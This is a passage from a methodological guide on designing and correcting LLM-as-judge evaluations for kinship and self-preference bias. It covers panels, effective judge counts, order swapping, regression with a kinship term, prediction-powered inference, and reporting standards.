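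For criteria that do need a judge, the format affects self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when open models compared two answers than when they scored one answer at a time. They suggest that a judge recognises its own answer more easily when it appears beside another model's. Showing the judge all criteria in one prompt produced slightly less self-preference than showing them one at a time, and it needs fewer calls. Pairwise comparison still makes sense where nobody can break quality down into criteria.

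### Three ways to arrange the judges

With $N$ prompts, $C$ candidates and $J$ judges, comparing every pair of candidates in both orders takes $N \times C(C-1) \times J$ judgments. The table uses 500 prompts and three candidates.

| Design | Judgments | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated judge | 3,000 | A capable judge has no known relative among the candidates and does well on human-labelled examples | Its personal taste decides everything |
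| Panel of three without relatives | 9,000 | Several such judges exist and none is clearly best | The judges may share mistakes |
| Crossed panel of three, relatives included | 9,000 | Every capable judge may be related to some candidate | The raw scores still contain kinship bias |

Letting each judge score every candidate except its relatives creates a new bias when the scores are absolute. Suppose all three candidates in the example deserve 70 out of 100, Claude and Qwen score accurately, and GPT-5 gives every candidate six points too many. GPT-5 doesn't score A, so A averages 70. B and C each get one score of 76 and one of 70, so they average 73, and A comes last only because its relative is the judge that scores too high.

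In the programming scores that Guo and colleagues collected, no model scored itself, so a lenient judge raised every model's average except its own.

With pairwise verdicts, evaluators can instead exclude each judge from comparisons that involve its relatives. In the example, Claude would compare A with B, Qwen would compare A with C, and GPT-5 would compare B with C. This takes only 3,000 judgments, but each result then depends on a single judge, and pairs marked "unknown" in the table could still be related.

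### When every capable judge may be related

If every judge is related to some candidate, the evaluator can try to give each candidate the same number of relatives on the panel. Suppose each judge in the example adds six points to its relative's win rate. When A meets B, GPT-5 adds six points for A and Qwen adds six for B, so the biases cancel in the panel's average. They cancel fully only if they are equal. If GPT-5 adds twelve points and Qwen adds six, A gains two points in the panel's average.

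Balance can't help if all the judges are related to the same candidate, so the evaluator might then look for a smaller, unrelated judge. Verga and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, both much cheaper than GPT-4, agreed with people at least as well as GPT-4 did on most of their tests. For the factual questions, those judges had human-written reference answers, which make judging easier. On tasks without reference answers, human judges may be the only sound choice, at least for the comparisons that matter most.

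The choice of judges can change which model wins. *Who Judges Matters* used a panel balanced across its four model families as the standard. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different outcome than the balanced panel did in 18.5% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%).

Kinship doesn't account for all of the effect that the choice of judges has on outcomes. Removing one family from an otherwise balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using only Gemma judges changed 58.3%, probably because Gemma mostly chose whichever answer came first. An evaluator should recompute the result without each judge family in turn, which needs no new judgments, and be cautious about any ranking that changes.

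### What panels achieve

Verga and colleagues popularised the idea of a jury, using three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On three sets of factual questions, the jury's agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The jury cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 at the prices of the day. Its ranking of models was also closer to the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 as judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the human ranking placed that version fourth.

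The comparison slightly overstates the jury's advantage. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. The jury was also barely better than Haiku, the best single judge, which scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87. However, an evaluator might not have known beforehand to pick Haiku.

Pombal and colleagues measured how using a committee of judges affects self-preference. Five judges from five model families voted on whether each answer met each criterion, and the majority decided. The table shows the overestimation ratio on LiveCodeBench, where 1 means equal leniency.

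| Model | Judging itself alone | Judged by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The vote reduced the ratio significantly for every model except Qwen. On the simpler instructions of IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the changes there was statistically significant.

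In a vote of five, GPT-5 can turn its own failure into a pass only if the other four judges split evenly. So GPT-5's favouritism alone can't explain the remaining ratio of 4.2. Part of it probably reflects how hard strong models' failures are to spot, which would also explain why the committee was unusually strict with Gemma.

The analysis by Pombal and colleagues doesn't show what they also report, that the quality of the judges matters far more than the number of families. They looked at all 2,497 committees of two to six judges, but they tried to explain the members' average self-preference when judging alone, not the committee's. More accurate members had *higher* self-preference ratios, probably because GPT-5 is both accurate and strongly self-preferring. Work on the mistakes that judges share provides better evidence on quality and diversity.

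### Counting independent judges

Suppose each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\bar\phi$. The average of $k$ judges then has variance $\sigma^2(1 + (k-1)\bar\phi)/k$. The average of $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

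Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven families. They labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators supplied the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Here is the effective number for other sizes and correlations:

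| Judges | Correlation 0.2 | 0.391 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

At the correlation Kohli measured between judges, five judges provide about 90% as much independent information as nine. On a pairwise preference task, which is closer to an ordinary model comparison, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

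The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely narrowed the gap. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer, the effective number was only 2.67.

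The best single judge matched the panel on this task and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three others. Kohli needed the human labels to identify that judge, which was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. An evaluator who wants a single judge therefore has to test the candidates on examples from the actual task.

Choosing one judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judge in each family tended to fail on the same hard items. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Choosing judges from different companies is a reasonable precaution against family preference, but it is a poor way to find judges that make different mistakes.

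Measured errors are a better guide to choosing judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges amounted to only about two effective votes on similar tasks. They then took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with models whose errors differed more. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, although the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. Choosing judges this way requires human labels, and the evaluator should test the chosen panel on items not used to choose it.

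A panel with a low effective number of judges can still reduce the effect of kinship on scores. If one judge in five adds ten points to its relative's score and the other four add nothing, the average rises by only two points, however correlated the judges' other errors are. But averaging can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

### Having one model audit another

A second model can read the judge's reasoning and give the final verdict, as an alternative to voting. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-72B as the first model and models from five other families as auditors. They planted a misleading cue in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that most people or leading experts favour a certain option. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, with averages calculated from the published results.

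| Auditor | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Distraction | User's opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 60.5 |

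GPT-4o was the only auditor that clearly improved on having none. Kimi K2.5 was the worst auditor, although it resisted three of the four cues better than any other model when it answered alone. A model that judges well on its own may therefore be a bad auditor, and an untested auditor can do more harm than good.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that auditing within a family is not enough. But their only same-family chain, in which Qwen2.5-72B audited the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, isn't a fair comparison because it started with a different model from the other chains. None of the planted cues involved kinship either. Until someone tests whether an outside auditor corrects family preference, evaluators will usually do better spending the money on another independent judge.

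### Swapping the order of answers

Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so evaluators usually show each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the winner changes. In *Who Judges Matters*, the reversal rate averaged 55.4% across judges, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. If it ignores content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, they conflict with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Gemma's 78.8% reversal rate fits a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time. A reversal rate above 50% is therefore a good reason to replace the judge, but a lower rate doesn't show that the judge is reliable, since random choice or mild position bias could also produce it.

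Counting reversals as ties also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a judge chooses by position on 60% of prompts and prefers candidate A on 70% of the rest. A's score is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70%, or 58%. Any family preference looks smaller for the same reason, so an unstable judge can seem fairer than it is.

One possible remedy is to ask the judge how strongly it prefers its choice. If it strongly prefers A when A comes first and slightly prefers B when B comes first, the average still leans towards A. The evaluator would need to test this on human-labelled pairs, because a judge's stated strength of preference may mean little. Swapping the order doubles the number of judgments, but the evaluator can't measure the reversal rate without it.

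### Removing criteria that judges dispute

A vague criterion lets a judge's preferences affect its verdict. Pombal and colleagues found that dropping criteria on which judges disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval. Agreement is the share of judge pairs that give the same verdict. With five judges, six of the ten pairs agree when the split is four to one, and four agree when it is three to two. A threshold of 0.6 would keep a criterion with the first split and drop one with the second.

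Judges can agree and still be wrong. On instructions that every candidate had failed, Pombal and colleagues' five judges agreed more than chance would predict, so they must have wrongly passed some of the same failures. Filtering doesn't remove these shared mistakes. It may also remove the hardest criteria, which could be the ones that separate two good candidates.

The evaluator should therefore set the threshold on pilot answers from models outside the comparison, before seeing any candidate's score. If a disputed criterion covers something important, rewriting it or having people grade it is better than deleting it. On HealthBench, criteria about emergency referrals roughly doubled a judge's extra odds of overrating its own answer, but a medical evaluation can hardly leave those criteria out.

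### A minimum design and a stronger one

The minimum design suits comparisons between candidates that are probably far apart. The stronger design is for close results or for rankings that other people will rely on. Both designs assume three candidates and 500 prompts.

| Decision | Minimum | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | Fill in the role table from documents | Also audit the unknown relations that could change the choice of judge |
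| Checkable criteria | Use a program for format, length and code | Also test each check on correct answers from several models |
| Judges | One capable judge with no known relative; if none exists, one unrelated judge per pair | A crossed panel of five, with relatives spread evenly over the candidates |
| Human labels | 100 examples, enough to estimate an 80% accuracy to within about eight points | 200 examples to choose the panel and measure shared errors, and 200 more to confirm it |
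| Order | Both orders, with the reversal rate reported | The same, and replace any judge that reverses more than half the time |
| Disputed criteria | Have a second person read the criteria and rewrite vague ones | Filter on pilot answers with a fixed threshold, and send important disputed criteria to people |
| Other texts | Use questions, references and a baseline from outside the candidates' families | Also repeat a sample with different ones |
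| Reporting | Name every model in every role | Also give results for each judge, and without each judge family |
| Model judgments | 3,000 | 15,000, plus the pilot |

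## Correcting scores after the evaluation

After collecting the judgments, an evaluator can still estimate how much kinship changed the scores and subtract that amount. This only works if unrelated judges, or people, scored some of the same answers.

### Rescoring the four-family panel

The averages published in *Who Judges Matters* are enough to work through an example correction. The table shows each family's support, in percent, under four ways of scoring. For the last column, we assume that each judge gives its own family a bonus and takes those points equally from the other three families, and we remove that bonus.

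| Family | Own judge only | All four judges | Related judge dropped | Bonus removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 56.3 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 53.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.0 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 44.0 | 42.1 | 43.7 |

If every developer reported its own judge's result, Gemma would lead Llama by 0.1 points. Llama leads in the other three columns, by 3.7 to 5.6 points. No other ranks change, but Qwen's lead over Llama shrinks from 7.8 points with their own judges to 4.6 with all four judges and 3.0 after removing the bonus.

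The four-judge average needed little correction because each family had one related judge on the panel, so the bonuses mostly cancelled. The estimated bonuses are 6.0 to 6.9 points for three of the families but only 1.2 for Llama, so the average underrates Llama by 1.3 points.

Dropping the related judge doesn't fix this. In pairwise comparisons, any points a judge adds to its own family's score come out of the other families' scores. The three judges left to score Llama are the ones with large bonuses for their own families, so Llama loses 2.1 points to them, while the other families lose about 1.5.

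The last column depends on the assumption that judges take the points equally from all the others, and these averages aren't enough to test it. A bonus estimated with one set of judges may also be wrong for another. When the researchers repeated the judging with smaller models from the same families, Qwen's advantage under its own judge fell from 7.6 points to 3.7, and Gemma's rose from 8.4 to 11.5.

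### Adding a kinship term

Dropping scores from related judges can distort results more when judges give absolute scores, because some judges are stricter than others. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as emotional companions, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 rate 28 models from 1 to 10. The judges favoured models from their own company by 0.21 points in English and 0.28 in Chinese, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 0.95 points apart in English.

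Claude was the strictest of the three judges. Suppose it scores 0.60 points below the panel's average, while the other two score 0.25 and 0.35 points above the average. Dropping Claude as a judge of Claude models removes its 0.21-point bias, which lowers those models' average score by 0.07 points. But it also raises their average by 0.30 points, because the two remaining judges are more lenient.

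*CompanionBench* therefore keeps every judge and estimates each one's severity together with each model's quality. This puts all models on one scale even if some scores are missing, but it doesn't remove kinship bias. When every judge scores every model, a least-squares fit of this kind returns each model's average score, which still includes the 0.07 kinship bonus. In the English ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GLM-5 by 8.04 to 7.98, and only Sonnet has a relative on the panel. A typical kinship bonus would be enough to explain that lead.

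Removing the bias takes one more term. In the notation used earlier for judges and candidates, the score that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$ becomes

$$S(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + k\,R_{jc} + \varepsilon_{jc}$$

where $a_j$ is the judge's leniency, $b_c$ is the candidate's quality, $R_{jc}$ is 1 if the two are related and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the kinship bonus. Here is an invented panel:

| Judge | Related to | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
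|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Qwen | B | 70 | 76 | 68 |
| Claude | C | 70 | 72 | 72 |

GPT-5 scores its relative A six points above C. Qwen, which is related to neither, scores A two points above C, so the other four points are GPT-5's bonus to A. The regression makes all such comparisons at once and gives a bonus of four points, with B two points better than A and A two points better than C. Dropping the related judges would instead put A last with 70 points, behind C with 71 and B with 75.

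The regression needs at least one unrelated judge for every candidate. With enough data, the evaluator can estimate separate bonuses for teachers and for more distant relatives. A regression with a separate bonus for every pair of judge and candidate would fit any scores, so it could not measure quality.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate a judge's bonuses with a regression that also includes human scores, and suggest subtracting those bonuses from the judge's later ratings. This assumes that judges and people otherwise score answers the same way. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do but writes short ones itself, the regression can miss real self-preference.

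### Biases that the judges share

Suppose all three judges in the example add five points to any answer with headings, and only B uses headings. The regression would count those five points as part of B's quality, however many answers the judges scored.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a general version of this for pairwise comparisons. Let $\theta_a$ be the quality of answer $a$, let $x_a$ be 1 if the answer has some feature, such as extra elaboration, and let $h$ be the judge's liking for that feature. Apart from the order of the answers, the judge's choice between $a$ and $b$ depends only on

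$$(\theta_a + h x_a) - (\theta_b + h x_b)$$

Raising the quality of every answer with the feature by some amount and lowering $h$ by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't show which explanation is right. On 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $h$. Software will still print an estimate, but it comes from the software's built-in assumptions.

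Xu and colleagues list membership in the judge's family as one feature an evaluator might correct for. With a single judge, that correction has this problem, because each candidate either is or isn't related to that judge. The kinship regression avoids the problem because the same candidate is related to one judge and not to another.

The equivalent for a feature of style is to present the same content with and without it. Xu and colleagues did this with terse and elaborated versions of the same answers, which made it possible to estimate the judges' preference for elaboration from their verdicts. An evaluator could likewise compare a related model's usual layout with plain text. This would measure how much the layout raises the judge's scores, but not whether it helps readers.

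### Correcting with human labels

People can reveal a bias that all the judges share. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores many items, people score a small random sample of similar items, and the evaluator uses that sample to measure the judge's average error. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the judge's verdict and $Y$ for the human one, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the judge alone scores $n$ items, and both the judge and people score another $m$, the corrected win rate is

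$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{Y}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j\big)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any $n$ and $m$. The proof treats the human verdicts as the truth, so the correction can't remove a bias that people share with the judge. The paper's formula for the variance simplifies to

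$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{e - d^2}{m}$$

where $p$ is the judge's win rate for the candidate, $e$ is the share of items on which judge and people disagree, and $d$ is the judge's average error.

For example, a judge picks candidate B over A on 60% of 500 prompts. On another 100 prompts, the judge picks B 62 times and people pick B 54 times, so the judge overrates B by eight points and the corrected win rate is 52%. If the judge and people disagree on 20 of the 100, the 95% margin of error is 9.6 points. The 100 human labels alone give 54% with a margin of 9.8 points, so the judge's 500 extra verdicts reduce the margin by only 0.2 points.

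The judge reduces the amount of human labeling needed only if its verdicts usually match people's. The table shows how many human labels are needed to reduce the margin to five points, assuming 5,000 judge verdicts and the same eight-point bias.

| Judge and people disagree on | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% of items | about 160 |
| 20% | about 320 |
| 30% | about 490 |
| No judge, human labels only | about 380 |

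At 30% disagreement, this basic method does worse than ignoring the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge beats human-only evaluation only in some conditions, depending on how often the judge is right about good and bad answers.

Published minimums are much lower than these numbers, but they are meant for a different purpose. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a software package, evalstats, that requires at least 15 human labels before it reports statistics on a judge. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, its corrected tests kept false alarms, meaning reported differences that don't exist, at the intended rate even when several judge biases occurred together. Controlling false alarms doesn't make 15 labels enough to measure kinship bias. In the example above, they would give a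 margin of about 23 points.

Xu and colleagues tested labels for the smaller task of deciding whether to apply a correction for elaborate answers. Their rule applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the raw scores do. With five labels, the rule wrongly applied the correction in two of 6,000 trials, and with ten or more it never did. But it often left out a useful correction. When the correction was warranted, the rule applied it in 34% of cases with ten labels, 59% with 40, and 51% with 60.

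The evaluator also has to label outputs from relatives and other models separately. Suppose a judge overrates its relative by 12 points and scores an unrelated candidate correctly. A sample drawn equally from both shows an average error of six points, and subtracting six from each score still leaves the relative 12 points too far ahead. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend splitting the sample by scoring criterion and by whether the model belongs to the judge's family. The numbers in the table therefore apply to each candidate, or to each pair in a head-to-head comparison. An evaluator with few labels should use them on the closest results.

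Sometimes people label smaller units than the ones the evaluation scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search engines, where people label single documents but the metric covers a whole query. A rubric evaluation has a similar mismatch if people check single criteria and the benchmark reports a total.

### Methods tested on related models

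Li and colleagues tried five remedies for preference leakage on pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 was the judge, and the pairs included answers from its student models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

Their measure, error bias, is the difference between two error rates. The first is how often the judge picks the target model's answer when people preferred the other one, and the second is how often it picks the other answer when people preferred the target's. If the first rate is 30% and the second is 12%, the error bias is 18 points.

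| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One adjustment for all cases (auto-calibration) | 20.7 |
| An adjustment based on similar cases (contextual calibration) | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration was the only remedy that helped much. It estimates the judge's bias from held-out examples similar to each case, so it can subtract more where the judge is more biased. Auto-calibration subtracts the same amount everywhere and made the result worse. These results fit the argument for measuring related models separately, though the test didn't vary kinship.

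Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result is preliminary, and they report no margins of error. Error bias can also fall to zero if a judge makes both mistakes equally often, so a remedy that made the judge pick at random would look perfect by this measure. It is unclear which bias they measured. Their main text describes pairs with one answer from a GPT-4 student, but the appendix pairs a student's answer with GPT-4's own. If GPT-4's answer is the target, the test measures how much GPT-4 favours its own answers over its student's, which is self-preference rather than leakage.

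The paraphrasing result seems to conflict with the same researchers' other experiment, in which removing style or formatting roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini. One explanation is that an ordinary paraphrase changes words but leaves headings, lists and sentence rhythm largely intact. Removing only the wording barely changed leakage for Llama and Gemini, from 18.8% to 18.2%, but lowered it from 17.5% to 11.2% for GPT-4o and Gemini.

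The two experiments also used different measures. The leakage score compares two judges reading the same rewritten answers, so a change in quality affects both. Error bias compares one judge with people who had read the original answers, so a judge that correctly marks down an answer damaged by paraphrasing may be counted as wrong. The experiments used different models too, and a change from 17.8 to 18.7 could be noise.

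Chen and colleagues reduced self-preference by rewriting both answers into one named style, which removes more of the difference between them than paraphrasing each one separately. An evaluator who tries rewriting should therefore strip the formatting and impose a common layout, then have people check a sample for lost content. I would use the result to check the original ranking rather than replace it, since readers will see the original answers.

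Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested a change to the judge's instructions that needs no human labels. They collected pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own. Among 20 judges, the difference ranged from +30.7 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −22.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

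Yang and colleagues asked four judges with a strong positive bias to pick separate winners on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the overall winner decided by majority. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. Most of the reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three judges' bias must have fallen by an average of only 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the mean. Asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse, so the small improvement that Li and colleagues found from it may not carry over to other judges.

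The method is easy to try but unproven for related models. Yang and colleagues studied judges' own answers and say they couldn't fully separate self-preference from family effects. They also say they kept the two scoring models' families out of the test, but two of the four judges were Gemma models, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, one of the scoring models.

### Sensitivity analysis for unknown lineage

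An evaluator who doesn't know whether a candidate is related to a judge can still calculate how large a bonus from that judge would account for the candidate's lead. It equals the lead divided by the share of the panel that might be related to the candidate. Suppose candidate C beats a baseline on 56% of prompts and candidate B on 53%, and C may have learned from Claude. A bonus of three points would account for C's lead if Claude is the only judge, but it would take 15 points if Claude is one of five judges with equal weight.

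| Lead in points | Only judge may be related | One of three | One of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 30 |

The evaluator then compares the required bonus with measured ones. The family preferences in *Who Judges Matters* were 3.4 to 8.4 points, so none of them would erase a three-point lead on a panel of three. The bonus from a judge that had taught the candidate might, since Gemini overrated its own students by 12.8 and 18.9 points relative to human votes in Li and colleagues' experiments. If both candidates may have relatives on the panel, the relevant figure is the difference between the two bonuses, each weighted by the share of the panel related to that candidate.

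Because the lead is uncertain, a cautious correction uses the low end of the lead's confidence interval. A three-point lead with an interval from one to five points counts as a one-point lead.

When kinship is uncertain, reporting the ranking both with and without it is more useful than multiplying the bonus by the probability of kinship. If there is a 20% chance that C learned from Claude and the bonus would be ten points, the expected inflation is two points. But the real inflation is probably close to either zero or ten, so a two-point correction would be wrong in both cases.

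Small leads are common on public leaderboards. *Who Judges Matters* uses a top-ten list retrieved from AlpacaEval 2.0 in May 2026, in which the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points. The average family preference in the paper was 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps. If that preference applied in full, it could move a model up about six places at the median spacing.

The researchers offer this only as a comparison of scale. They measured average support among four families of open models, while AlpacaEval reports win rates against a fixed baseline and adjusts them for length. The bonus would also reorder two neighbouring models only if the judge favoured one more than the other. Still, the comparison is a good reason to treat neighbours about a point apart as tied when one may be related to the judge.

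### Using a fingerprint score in the correction

When lineage is uncertain, an evaluator could replace the yes-or-no term $R_{jc}$ in the regression with a measure of how closely the candidate's style matches the judge's, such as a SCOUT score. Li and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using an outside detector of relatedness to help adjust biased verdicts. They didn't test it, and no published study seems to have checked whether a fingerprint score makes corrected rankings more accurate.

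The closest evidence comes from *Who Judges Matters*, where judges' preference for related models overlapped heavily with the probability they assigned to the text. This doesn't show that subtracting the effect of familiarity brings scores closer to human judgment.

It could easily do the opposite, since a judge's style may resemble a candidate's because both write well. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with length. On LLMBar, a benchmark that includes wrong answers designed to look attractive, correcting for length and formatting raised one judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86% on one subset. But on SummEval, where longer summaries tended to be better, the method found only 43% of the best summaries after correcting for length, down from 52%.

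Testing the idea would be fairly simple. Li and colleagues' student models have known teachers, so a researcher could score each student's similarity to each judge, fit the regression on half of the human-labelled comparisons, and see whether it predicts the labels in the other half better than the raw scores do. Until someone does this, a fingerprint score is more useful for deciding which candidates need human labels than for changing their scores.

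### What to report

A reader should be able to undo the correction and see which conclusions depend on it. The report should include:

- raw and corrected scores side by side, with the raw scores from each judge;
- which relations the correction counted as kinship, and whether each one is documented or inferred;
- the formula, the estimated bonus with its margin of error, and whether the evaluator chose the formula before seeing the ranking;
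- the number of human labels for each candidate, how the evaluator sampled them, and how often the judge and people disagreed;
- agreement with people before and after the correction, on labels that played no part in fitting it;
- any rewriting of the answers, with the results of a human check for lost content;
- confidence intervals that include the uncertainty of the correction itself;
- for each close pair with an uncertain relation, the bonus that would reverse the order, next to the measured bonuses used for comparison;
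- a tie wherever a plausible bonus would reverse the order.
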